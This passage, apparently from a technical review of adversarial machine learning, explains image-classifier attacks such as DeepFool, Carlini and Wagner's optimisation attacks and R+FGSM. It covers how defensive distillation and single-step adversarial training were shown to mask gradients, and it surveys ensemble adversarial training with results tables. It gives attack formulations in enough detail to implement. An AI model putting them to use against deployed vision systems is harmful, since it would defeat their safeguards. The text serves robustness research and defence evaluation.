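DeepFool also has an L∞ version, which changes every pixel by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of wₖ. With two classes, this is an FGSM step with two improvements. DeepFool calculates the step size instead of taking it from the user, and it can correct the result in another round.

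For each network, Moosavi-Dezfooli's team compared DeepFool with FGSM at the smallest budget that fooled the model on 90% of the images. They measured the L2 length of the perturbation as a fraction of the length of the image:

| Network | Data | DeepFool: size | FGSM: size | DeepFool: time | FGSM: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 110 ms | 20 ms |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 1,100 ms | 180 ms |
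| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 510 ms | 50 ms |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 800 ms | 80 ms |

DeepFool took 5 to 10 times as long as FGSM and found perturbations 5 to 25 times smaller. It was slightly more accurate than L-BFGS and more than 30 times faster.

The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it uses L2 distance and applies one budget to every image, so the images on which the model was easiest to fool received much larger changes than they needed. With the L∞ version of DeepFool and L∞ distances, the gap on MNIST and CIFAR-10 shrank to a factor of two to three. On some datasets, FGSM could not fool the model on every image, however large the budget.

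These differences affected conclusions about training. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team trained each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network for five more passes over the data, using only adversarial examples. With DeepFool's examples, the average distance to an adversarial example rose by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on Network in Network. With FGSM's examples, that distance sometimes fell, and the networks classified ordinary images less accurately. LeNet's test error on MNIST, initially 1%, rose to 4.4% with FGSM's examples and fell to 0.8% with DeepFool's.

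They suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large, so that some altered digits no longer belonged to their original class. To check, they trained on DeepFool perturbations that they had doubled and tripled in size, and robustness fell in the same way. Goodfellow's group had found that training on FGSM examples reduced error on clean images, but the group had mixed those examples with ordinary images from the start.

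Moosavi-Dezfooli's team measured one of the FGSM-trained networks with FGSM, which made the benefit of training look larger than DeepFool did. FGSM also failed to show that the network became less robust after the first extra training pass, so a tester using only FGSM would have concluded that the training worked from the beginning.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the L-BFGS formulation and tested each design choice in it. Their L2 attack solves

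minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is a function that is zero or less exactly when the model gives the chosen label t. Here c multiplies f, so a larger c pushes harder for the label and a smaller c for closeness.

They tried seven versions of f. The one they adopted uses the logits, Z:

f(x′) = max( largest Zᵢ(x′) among the other classes − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the target class's logit falls short of the highest logit. If the highest logit is 12 and the target's is 5, then f = 7. Once the target has the highest logit, f stays at zero and only the distance term remains, so the optimiser starts moving the image back towards the original. A positive κ requires the target's logit to exceed all others by at least κ, which produces a more confident error.

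The quality of the adversarial examples differed by a factor of three between the best and worst choices of f. The worst was cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had used. Three versions based on the softmax probabilities reached a randomly chosen label on only 44–55% of attempts, while the logit version always succeeded.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the problem with cross-entropy to how much its gradient grows during the attack. The average gradient was about one millionth close to the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to move the optimiser at the start is therefore about a million times too large later on, and the optimiser then changes the label without keeping the distance small. Logits change at a fairly even rate between the image and the adversarial example, so one value of c works throughout the attack.

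Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner avoid clipping with a change of variables:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of w gives a valid pixel and the optimiser can search over w without restrictions.

The best choice of c is usually the smallest value for which the attack succeeds, and the attack finds it by binary search. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each example and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a widely used optimiser, for each value, for a total of 200,000 gradients for one image and one target label.

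| Attack | Gradients per example |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 |
| Basic iterative method, budget 8/255 | 10 |
| DeepFool, ten classes | up to about 30 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | up to 200,000 |

Much of that computation was unnecessary. Carlini and Wagner note that Adam usually came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) ran a version of their attack with nine values of c, which used an average of 54,007 steps on MNIST. The paper's own attack came within 5% of that version's distance in 100 steps. When Carlini and Wagner's attack was also limited to 100 steps, it failed noticeably more often on the hardest labels.

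Their L∞ attack penalises every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold. The L∞ distance depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so minimising it directly makes an optimiser alternate between pixels, reducing the change to one while another grows. Whenever all the changes are below the threshold, the attack lowers the threshold by a tenth and runs again. A separate attack for L0 distance repeatedly runs the L2 attack and freezes the pixels that contribute least, until freezing any more would make the attack fail.

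### Success rates and distances compared with FGSM

Carlini and Wagner gave FGSM and the basic iterative method the same task as their L∞ attack: to reach a chosen label with the smallest budget that works. They counted a failure only if no budget at all produced the label. With target labels chosen at random, the results on 1,000 images per dataset were:

| Attack | MNIST: success, mean change | CIFAR-10: success, mean change | ImageNet: success, mean change |
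|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42%, 0.26 | 51%, 0.029 | 2%, 0.064 |
| Basic iterative method | 100%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.014 | 99%, 0.01 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack | 100%, 0.16 | 100%, 0.013 | 100%, 0.006 |

The mean changes include only successful attacks, which makes FGSM look better than it is because its failures on difficult images are left out. Most of the improvement comes simply from taking small steps. The more elaborate attack reduces the mean change by a further 7% on CIFAR-10, 16% on MNIST and 40% on ImageNet.

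For the hardest target label of each image, FGSM's success rate was 0% on MNIST and ImageNet and 1% on CIFAR-10, while the basic iterative method succeeded on at least 98% of images. For the easiest label, FGSM succeeded on at least 99% of images in every dataset, and all three attacks needed a mean change of only 0.004 on ImageNet, or about one brightness step out of 255. FGSM had failed on a third of ImageNet images in Kurakin's experiment, but there it had only one attempt at each image. Carlini and Wagner gave it many attempts, because they approximated the easiest label by trying 100 target classes per image.

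Carlini and Wagner state that their attacks found closer examples than earlier ones in every case, but their results contain an exception. For the easiest label on CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method needed a mean change of 0.0078, while their L∞ attack needed 0.0092. Their examples were clearly closer than DeepFool's, with mean L2 distances of 1.36 versus 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 versus 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 versus 0.91 on ImageNet.

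They declined to publish exact running times because they had optimised only some of the implementations. They roughly estimated that their L2 and L∞ attacks ran 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and that every attack took no more than a few minutes per image. That is easily fast enough for an attacker with one target, but far too slow for adversarial training.

### Defensive distillation

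Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). This defence is meant to make a network less sensitive to changes in its input by training it on another network's probabilities. It divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax function. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even.

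The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image. A badly written 7 might receive 60% for 7 and 40% for 1. The defender then trains a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature. The defender sets the temperature to 1 when using the second network.

The reported protection was nearly complete. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST (rounded in later work to "from 95% to 0.5%") and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Protection grew with the temperature. On MNIST, the attack succeeded on 91% of attempts at T = 1, 24.67% at T = 5 and 0.45% at T = 100.

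Those figures come from the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which the same group had designed, not from FGSM. The saliency map attack computes how each pixel affects the score of every class, picks the pixels that most favour the target label, sets them to an extreme value and repeats. If it has not succeeded after 112 changes, about one pixel in seven of an MNIST image, it stops. The test made 900 attempts per network, using nine target labels for each of 100 images.

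In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) repeated the MNIST test with FGSM on all 10,000 test images. With ε = 0.3, FGSM fooled an ordinary network on 88.03% of images and the network distilled at T = 100 on less than 1.5%.

#### How distillation stops FGSM

During training at T = 100, the softmax function divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger to produce confident answers. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this by adding up the absolute values of the ten logits. The total averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the softmax function no longer divides these large logits.

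The gradient that FGSM uses is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

g = (p_y − 1)∇Z_y + Σ pₖ∇Zₖ, summed over the wrong classes k

where pₖ is the probability of class k and y is the true class. Suppose that the true class of an ordinary network leads its only serious rival by 5. The rival's probability is then about 0.7%, which is enough to give a usable gradient. With a lead of 500, the rival's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The true class has a probability of exactly 1, every weight in the sum is zero, and so is the gradient. The sign of zero is zero, and FGSM returns the original image.

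FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a very small gradient alone would not make it fail. It fails because rounding has erased the signs. This does not make the model more robust, since the logits still respond to the pixels and only the last layer hides the response.

That explanation doesn't fully account for FGSM's failure. Dividing the logits by T makes L-BFGS work on distilled networks, but Carlini and Wagner report that FGSM still fails after the division, and say they can't explain why.

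*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) gives direct evidence that distilled networks can still be fooled when FGSM fails against them. It tested networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM examples computed from these networks' own gradients failed, but FGSM examples computed on an ordinary substitute network fooled them at every temperature.

#### How the defence fell

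In July 2016, the same month as Papernot and McDaniel's FGSM test, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence with a modified saliency map attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The modified attack divided the logits by T, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities and used a simpler rule for choosing pixels. Against a network distilled at T = 100, it produced the chosen label on 96.4% of attempts, changing 36 pixels on average. By this measure, the distilled network was slightly easier to fool than an ordinary one, on which the attack succeeded on 86% of attempts and needed 45 pixels.

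Their L0, L2 and L∞ attacks then succeeded on 100% of images from both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacks use differences between logits rather than softmax outputs, so saturated probabilities don't affect them. If all the logits are 100 times larger, the search yields a smaller c.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. That is a fair summary of their MNIST results, where distillation raised the mean L2 distance for random targets from 1.76 to 2.2 and the mean L∞ distance from 0.16 to 0.18. On CIFAR-10, distillation increased the distances by about 80%, from 0.33 to 0.60 for L2 and from 0.013 to 0.023 for L∞, but a change of 0.023 is only about six brightness steps out of 255. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation between the temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example their L2 attack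 could find. Over the same range, the saliency map attack again failed more often as the temperature rose.

According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Papernot's group later published an extended version of defensive distillation that addressed its numerical problems. The survey classifies the defence as gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop pointing to adversarial examples that still exist.

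### How close strong attacks come to the true minimum

An attack that always succeeds may still return perturbations larger than necessary. Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured this excess in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) using Reluplex, an exact checker like the one Tjeng's group built. They started with the distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, then used Reluplex to check whether adversarial examples existed within smaller distances. They chose these distances by binary search until they knew the true minimum to within 0.001.

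Exact checking restricted them to a tiny MNIST network with three layers of 24 units and 97% accuracy. They tested ten images against all nine wrong labels, which gave 90 cases. For L∞ distance, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 within the time limit. In those 38, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. Averaged over the individual cases, the true minimum improved on the attack by about 12%. On a second network, adversarially trained by Mądry's method, Reluplex finished 81 cases. The averages there were 0.211 and 0.193, and the improvement was again about 12%.

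An excess of that size matters in a test with a fixed budget. With a budget of 0.3, an attack that always returned distances 12% above the minimum would miss every image whose nearest adversarial example lay between 0.268 and 0.3. This pattern fits Tjeng's exact tests, in which PGD missed mainly the examples near the limit of the budget.

Many errors were much larger than the average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% below the attack's distance, even on so small a network. In these cases the attack had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image a little towards the true solution, the attack found it, but moving the image a little in a random direction didn't help much. If the attack did badly on an image for one label, it was also likely to do badly on that image for others.

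The exact distances also make it possible to test adversarial training without relying on the strength of any attack. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In seven of those cases, though, the nearest adversarial example was closer after training, by 12.8% on average.

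These results may not carry over to larger networks. Even on this one, the cases Reluplex didn't finish were probably harder than the ones it did. On the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.063 over all 90 cases, compared with 0.042 over the 38 that Reluplex solved. Tjeng and colleagues later found exact minimum distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, which allowed larger tests, but still only on small networks.

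## 2016–2017: training on single-step examples at ImageNet scale

Researchers first tried adversarial training on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. ImageNet has more than a million training images, so the amount of computation an attack needs matters even more. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used single-step examples to train Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier they had also attacked with printed photographs. The trained network resisted single-step attacks very well but barely resisted iterative ones. Other experiments in 2017 showed that part of the apparent robustness arose because training had weakened the single-step attack.

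### The training procedure

Fifty machines each processed 32 images at a time. For every batch, the procedure was:

1. Choose 16 of the 32 images and draw a separate perturbation budget for each.
2. Attack those 16 images with one gradient step, using the network's current parameters.
3. Replace the 16 originals with their altered versions and leave the other 16 images as they are.
4. Update the parameters once, using the mixed batch.

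Kurakin and colleagues recommend batch normalisation for large networks, but found that it worked well only when each batch contained both clean and adversarial images. The mix matters because batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network according to their average and spread over the current batch. Earlier adversarial training had used small networks without batch normalisation.

The loss for a batch was

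(sum of the 16 clean losses + 0.3 × sum of the 16 adversarial losses) / (16 + 0.3 × 16)

The adversarial images therefore carried 4.8/20.8 of the weight, or about 23%. With only four adversarial images per batch, accuracy on single-step examples was already between 66% and 72%, depending on the budget. Replacing all 32 images instead of 16 barely improved this accuracy and reduced clean accuracy from 77.6% to 76.3%.

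The researchers varied the budget because a network trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that ε. They drew each budget from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, cut off at 16. About 72% of the training examples therefore had a budget below 8. These values are on a scale of 0 to 255, as are the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 budgets below.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" used a single targeted FGSM step towards the least likely of the 1,000 classes. The forward pass identifies that class and the backward pass computes the gradient for it, so the attack takes one forward and one backward pass per image, the same as FGSM. If that pair of passes counts as one unit of computation, an ordinary update on 32 images takes 32 units. Attacking 16 of them adds 16 units, or 50%. With a 20-step attack, the total would be 352 units, 11 times the ordinary amount.

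Kurakin and colleagues tried training on iterative examples. The network gained no robustness from them and lost significant accuracy on clean images. They suspected that a much larger network might be necessary.

### Single-step robustness without iterative robustness

The tests used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the percentage that each network classified correctly:

| Attack used in the test | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
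|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, least likely class | Standard | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Single-step, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Iterative, least likely class | Standard | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Iterative, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Basic iterative method | Standard | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
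| Basic iterative method | Adversarial | 77.4 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

Adversarial training recovered almost all the accuracy lost to the single-step attack, and perturbation size made little difference. It raised accuracy against the iterative least-likely-class attack by 5.8 percentage points at the smallest perturbation size and 0.8 at the largest. The adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one under the basic iterative method at every perturbation size. A tester who used only the single-step attack would have reported 73.9% robust accuracy at ε = 16, when the true figure was at most 1.5%.

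Training on one single-step attack protected the network against the other single-step attacks the researchers tried, including FGSM. Networks trained on images with random perturbations instead were less accurate on FGSM examples than a network trained on only clean images.

Adversarial training slightly reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet images, whereas in the 2014 MNIST result it made the network more accurate on ordinary digits. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. This helps on a small dataset, where overfitting is the main problem. ImageNet networks still make many errors on their own training images, so further regularisation can do more harm than good.

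They also tested whether a larger network would do better. Adding two blocks of layers raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 78.1% on clean images and about 75% on single-step examples. In separate experiments, they varied the number of filters in each layer from half to twice the usual number. The largest adversarially trained networks were almost as accurate on single-step examples as on clean images, but they were all much less accurate on iterative examples.

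Changing the network's activation function gave a limited improvement. One alternative to the ReLU, a function whose output falls again for large inputs, raised accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack from 30.2% to 47.0% at ε = 2, but accuracy at ε = 16 was still only 2.4%. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points.

### Label leaking

The researchers preferred the least-likely-class attack partly because training on FGSM itself produced a strange result. When they trained and tested Inception v3 with FGSM, it was more accurate on the attacked images than on the originals:

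| Attack used for training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Single-step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM-trained network misclassified 23.4% of clean images but only 11.3% after they were attacked with ε = 8, so the attack must have corrected at least half of the network's original errors.

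Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels depends on that label. Because a single step is a simple, predictable transformation, a network that trains on millions of these patterns can learn to recognise them and recover the label from the perturbation, even when it would have misclassified the original image.

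If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear when the attack doesn't use the true label or when the perturbation is harder to predict. Accuracy on adversarial examples did not exceed clean accuracy with the least-likely-class attack, which doesn't use the true label, or with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are harder to predict.

The researchers counted a label as leaked when the network correctly classified an adversarial image made using the true label but misclassified the version made without it. In the MNIST network from 2014, they found at most 79 such cases among 10,000 test images, at ε = 0.3 on the scale of 0 to 1. Nobody had noticed the leak because the attack caused many more errors than that.

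"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" advised against testing robustness with attacks that use the true label, and suggested using the network's own predicted label instead. For training, it recommended the least likely class or a random class. After 90,000 updates, networks trained with attacks using these classes classified 76.3% and 76.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 74.9% for a network trained with FGSM. Avoiding the true label was not enough to make an example useful in training, since training with the predicted label left accuracy on FGSM examples at 40–43%, only slightly above the 37–41% of a network without adversarial training.

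In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) disputed the advice about training, arguing that it should use the stronger attack. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, FGSM did more damage than its least-likely-class version, both to an ordinary network and to networks trained with either attack. However, they generated the test examples from copies of a network saved at different points in its training. An attack that is strong when its gradients come from an early copy may still be weak, or leak labels, when they come from the current network.

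#### Does the effect depend on true labels?

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, observed label leaking in a network that had never trained on perturbations computed from true labels. They trained a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network with Kurakin's method, using only the least-likely-class attack. It correctly classified 92.3% of clean images, 86.0% of FGSM examples at ε = 2, and 95.2% of FGSM examples at ε = 16.

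They attributed the effect to the shape of the loss around each image. To test this, they measured the correlation between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at its FGSM version. In the adversarially trained network, the average correlation became slightly negative for budgets between about 1 and 3. Where the correlation is negative, moving further in the original direction tends to reduce the loss. In the earlier example, where the loss changes by 10ε − 40ε², any step longer than 0.25 leaves the loss below its starting value.

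Na and colleagues also explained how training on one attack could produce this shape for the other. The gradient at a least-likely-class example closely resembled the gradient at the FGSM example made from the same image, so training that reshaped the loss around one would also reshape it around the other.

Their experiment shows that a network can score above its clean accuracy on FGSM examples without having trained on them, so learning to recognise FGSM perturbations can't be the whole explanation. True labels may still matter, because the test examples that gave 95.2% accuracy used them, while accuracy on least-likely-class examples was 90.7% at ε = 16, below the clean figure. A slightly negative average correlation, measured on 128 images, can explain why accuracy recovers as the perturbation budget grows, but it is weaker evidence about why accuracy then exceeds the clean level.

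The two explanations may be compatible. A network that had learned to associate a perturbation with the correct label would have a lower loss further along the FGSM direction, as Na and colleagues describe. Kurakin's results also show a mild version of the effect without true labels, where the network trained on least-likely-class examples rose in accuracy from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8.

The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that label leaking doesn't occur when the training examples come from PGD. It attributes label leaking to FGSM's restricted set of examples, which makes overfitting easier. The PGD result fits both explanations, because PGD's perturbations are harder to predict and also account for the curvature of the loss.

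### Two ways to reduce the training loss

In 2017, Florian Tramèr, Kurakin and their colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained Inception v3. They argued that single-step training can achieve a low loss on single-step adversarial examples in two ways, only one of which makes a network robust.

Single-step training replaces the worst point in the min–max objective with the one FGSM returns:

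min over θ of E [ L(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y) ]

Because the gradient g also depends on θ, training can reduce this quantity in two ways. It can make the loss low throughout the ball, which is the robust minimum, or it can leave the loss high in part of the ball and change the gradient at x so that the FGSM step lands where the loss is low. Tramèr's group called the second outcome a degenerate minimum. Both outcomes can give the same low training loss, so the objective does not favor the robust one.

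The earlier two-pixel example illustrates a degenerate minimum. Single-step training would use only the corner that FGSM chooses. Because the loss there is low, at −0.8, training would not correct the model, even though the loss at another corner is 2.8.

Unlike ordinary overfitting, this problem doesn't show up when the network is tested with FGSM on new images. The tester computes the attack from the same misleading gradients, so a network at a degenerate minimum still does well, and only a different attack reveals the problem.

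Gradient descent could reach such a minimum even though, as Goodfellow's group had noted, it can't account for how the attack will change when the parameters change. Each update reduces the loss at the corner that FGSM currently produces. If the loss stays high at other corners, repeated updates can make the loss curve downwards along the FGSM direction, and the gradient at the original image then predicts the loss in the rest of the ball less accurately.

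#### Evidence from the trained network

Tramèr's group first measured how much of the possible damage the single-step attack achieved. Their approximation ratio was

loss reached by the single-step attack / loss reached by a strong iterative attack

The ratio divides the loss reached by a single step by the loss reached by the strong attack, which stands in for the true maximum. For the ordinary Inception v3, the ratio was 19%, so a single step was already a poor approximation of the maximum. Adversarial training reduced the ratio to 7%.

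They also compared the directions of the perturbations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 before training to 0.02 afterwards. If both attacks had moved every pixel by the full budget, they would have moved 56.5% of pixels in the same direction before training and 51% afterwards, compared with 50% by chance.

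The gradients were larger on average than in the ordinary network. If the low ratio had a harmless cause, with the loss having become very flat around the images, they should have been smaller. Plots showed that the loss curved sharply very close to the images, and that damaging inputs lay further away in directions the local gradient did not indicate.

The trained network's examples were also weaker against other networks. This is useful evidence because an undefended network has no protection of its own. If its accuracy is higher on examples from a defended source, those examples must be less damaging. Na and colleagues measured the difference with 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks and FGSM at ε = 16:

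| Network under attack | Accuracy on examples from an undefended network | Accuracy on examples from an adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 16.2% | 31.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 66.7% | 82.7% |

In both rows, examples transferred from an undefended network caused more errors than the white-box single-step attack. For the adversarially trained Inception v3 at ε = 16, the error rate was 40.8% under the strongest transferred attack and 26.6% under the white-box attack. The white-box attack was therefore missing adversarial examples, as it had with the 2014 MNIST network.

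By the usual definition, this is gradient masking, but unlike in defensive distillation, where the gradient vanishes, the gradient here is large and easy to compute but points in a direction that doesn't help the attacker. Na and colleagues reject the term for adversarial training, arguing that the network still exposes its gradients and merely distorts them along the attack's path. They agree that the single-step attack becomes weaker, so the disagreement is only about terminology.

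Tests on MNIST support the link with curvature. In two convolutional networks, FGSM's approximation ratio fell from 17% and 25% to 0% after adversarial training. In a network without convolutions, whose loss remained close to linear, it fell from 49% to 16%. Randomly removing input pixels during training also reduced the problem in one architecture, where the ratio fell from 25% to 8%, compared with 23% to 1% without the removal. It helped only marginally in the other architectures.

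#### When the gradients become misleading

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and compared the losses reached by FGSM and PGD during training. After 4,000 updates, the two attacks reached similar losses at ε = 8, but after 60,000, PGD reached a much higher loss than FGSM. When they trained the same architecture with PGD instead, the two losses stayed close throughout.

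As FGSM's budget increased, the average loss rose steadily in the PGD-trained network but not in the FGSM-trained one, where a larger perturbation could be less harmful than a smaller one. A tester can check for this warning sign without running an iterative attack.

Vivek, Mopuri and Babu had found another sign in 2018, when they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with FGSM and saved a copy after every pass through the data. The final network did well on FGSM examples computed from its own gradients but poorly on those computed from its early copies. They concluded that training had made the examples computed from the network weaker without making the network robust. They proposed reporting a network's lowest accuracy over examples from all the saved copies. This gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than the network's accuracy on its own examples, although it still depends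 on a single-step attack.

### R+FGSM: a random step before the gradient

If the misleading curvature is confined to a small area around each image, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr's group did this with R+FGSM, a two-part attack:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

adversarial image = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(g′)

where α is smaller than ε and g′ is the gradient of the loss at x′. The two moves together can't exceed the budget. The random move needs no gradient, so the attack costs the same as FGSM.

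On ImageNet, they used a least-likely-class version with ε = 16 and α = 8. They compared its error rates on 10,000 images with those of the ordinary single-step attack and a two-step attack that computes a gradient before each step:

| Network | Training | One step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Standard | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
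| Inception v3 | Single-step adversarial | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Standard | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Single-step adversarial | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step strengthened the attack against every network, so even ordinary training leaves the loss less smooth close to the images. The gain was about ten points against the standard Inception v3 and 38 points against the adversarially trained one. Most of the adversarially trained network's apparent robustness disappeared when the attacker took the gradient at a nearby point.

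The result is more striking because R+FGSM uses so little of its budget. With α = ε/2, it changes every pixel by 8 in a random direction, then by 8 in the direction chosen from the gradient. If the two changes agree, the pixel ends 16 away from its original value. If they disagree, it returns to that value, so about half the pixels should end up unchanged. On the trained Inception v3, changing about half the pixels in a better direction caused more than twice as many errors as changing all of them in the original direction.

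R+FGSM also did better than two gradient steps on Inception v3. Tramèr's group concluded that the network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. On Inception ResNet v2, however, a first step along the gradient was more useful than a random one. Both networks had masked gradients, but the masking was more severe in Inception v3.

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, adding the random step to FGSM raised the error rates of four adversarially trained networks from 2.2% to 14.8%, from 4.3% to 40.6%, from 3.7% to 17.1% and from 25.5% to 47.5%. It made little difference to the network trained with randomly missing pixels, whose error rate was 11.6% under FGSM and 11.1% under R+FGSM.

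As a possible remedy, Tramèr's group trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples instead, for 100 passes through the data. The network reached more than 90% accuracy on R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD, so it had become robust only to the attack used in training, despite that attack's randomness. In 2019–2020, other researchers made random starts work much better, but then encountered catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses robustness to iterative attacks during training.

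### Ensemble adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, the network's own gradients determine the attack, so a change in its parameters can weaken the examples it must learn from. Tramèr's group proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the examples from other fixed, already trained networks. The network being trained can't weaken those examples, so it can reduce its loss on them only by classifying them correctly.

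For each batch, the procedure picks either the current network or one of the fixed networks at random and uses its gradients to perturb half the images. The researchers trained two versions of Inception v3 this way, with two and three fixed networks, and one version of Inception ResNet v2. They then attacked each network directly and with examples transferred from three networks that had played no part in its training. The last column gives the highest error rate that any transferred attack caused at ε = 16:

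| Network | Training | Clean error | Error under white-box single-step attack | Error under worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
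| Inception ResNet v2 | Standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Single-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The method reduced errors from transferred attacks by about seven points on both architectures. Adding a third fixed network helped Inception v3 very little and made it much more vulnerable to the white-box single-step attack, probably because fewer of its training examples came from its own gradients. Most of the benefit thus came from using any fixed source at all, rather than a variety of them.

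Ensemble training also reduced gradient masking. The approximation ratio for Inception v3 rose from 7% to 13% with two fixed networks and to 18% with three, close to the ordinary network's 19%. Two gradient steps again caused more errors than a random step followed by one gradient step. With three fixed networks, the white-box attack caused more errors than any transferred attack, as expected when gradients are informative.

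The new networks had less masking but were still vulnerable to white-box attacks. Their error rates under R+FGSM and the iterative least-likely-class attack were about the same as those of the network that Kurakin's team had trained. The fixed networks supplied only single-step examples, so the new networks were not trained on the perturbations that an iterative attack produces.

Protection against transferred attacks was also limited. On MNIST, ensemble training with one fixed network reduced the worst transferred error from 29.3% to 17.2% for one architecture, but raised it from 32.5% to 38.6% for another. In the first round of a 2017 competition where attackers couldn't see the models, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 defences, with 95.3% accuracy on a deliberately easy set of ImageNet images. Later attacks designed for better transfer significantly reduced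 these networks' accuracy.

The amount of computation the method needs depends on whether the fixed networks already exist. Their gradients never change, so a developer can compute them once for the whole training set. With three fixed networks, only about one batch in four needs new gradients for the attack, so each pass takes less computation than in ordinary adversarial training. But the ensemble-trained Inception v3 needed about 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for Kurakin's version. Vivek and colleagues also point out that someone has to train every fixed network first, so the total computation grows with their number. Their alternative saves copies of the network during its own training, each time the loss has dropped by a set amount, and uses those copies to generate some of the FGSM examples. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it gave better worst-case accuracy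 than ensemble training for a wide range of budgets, again measured with FGSM.

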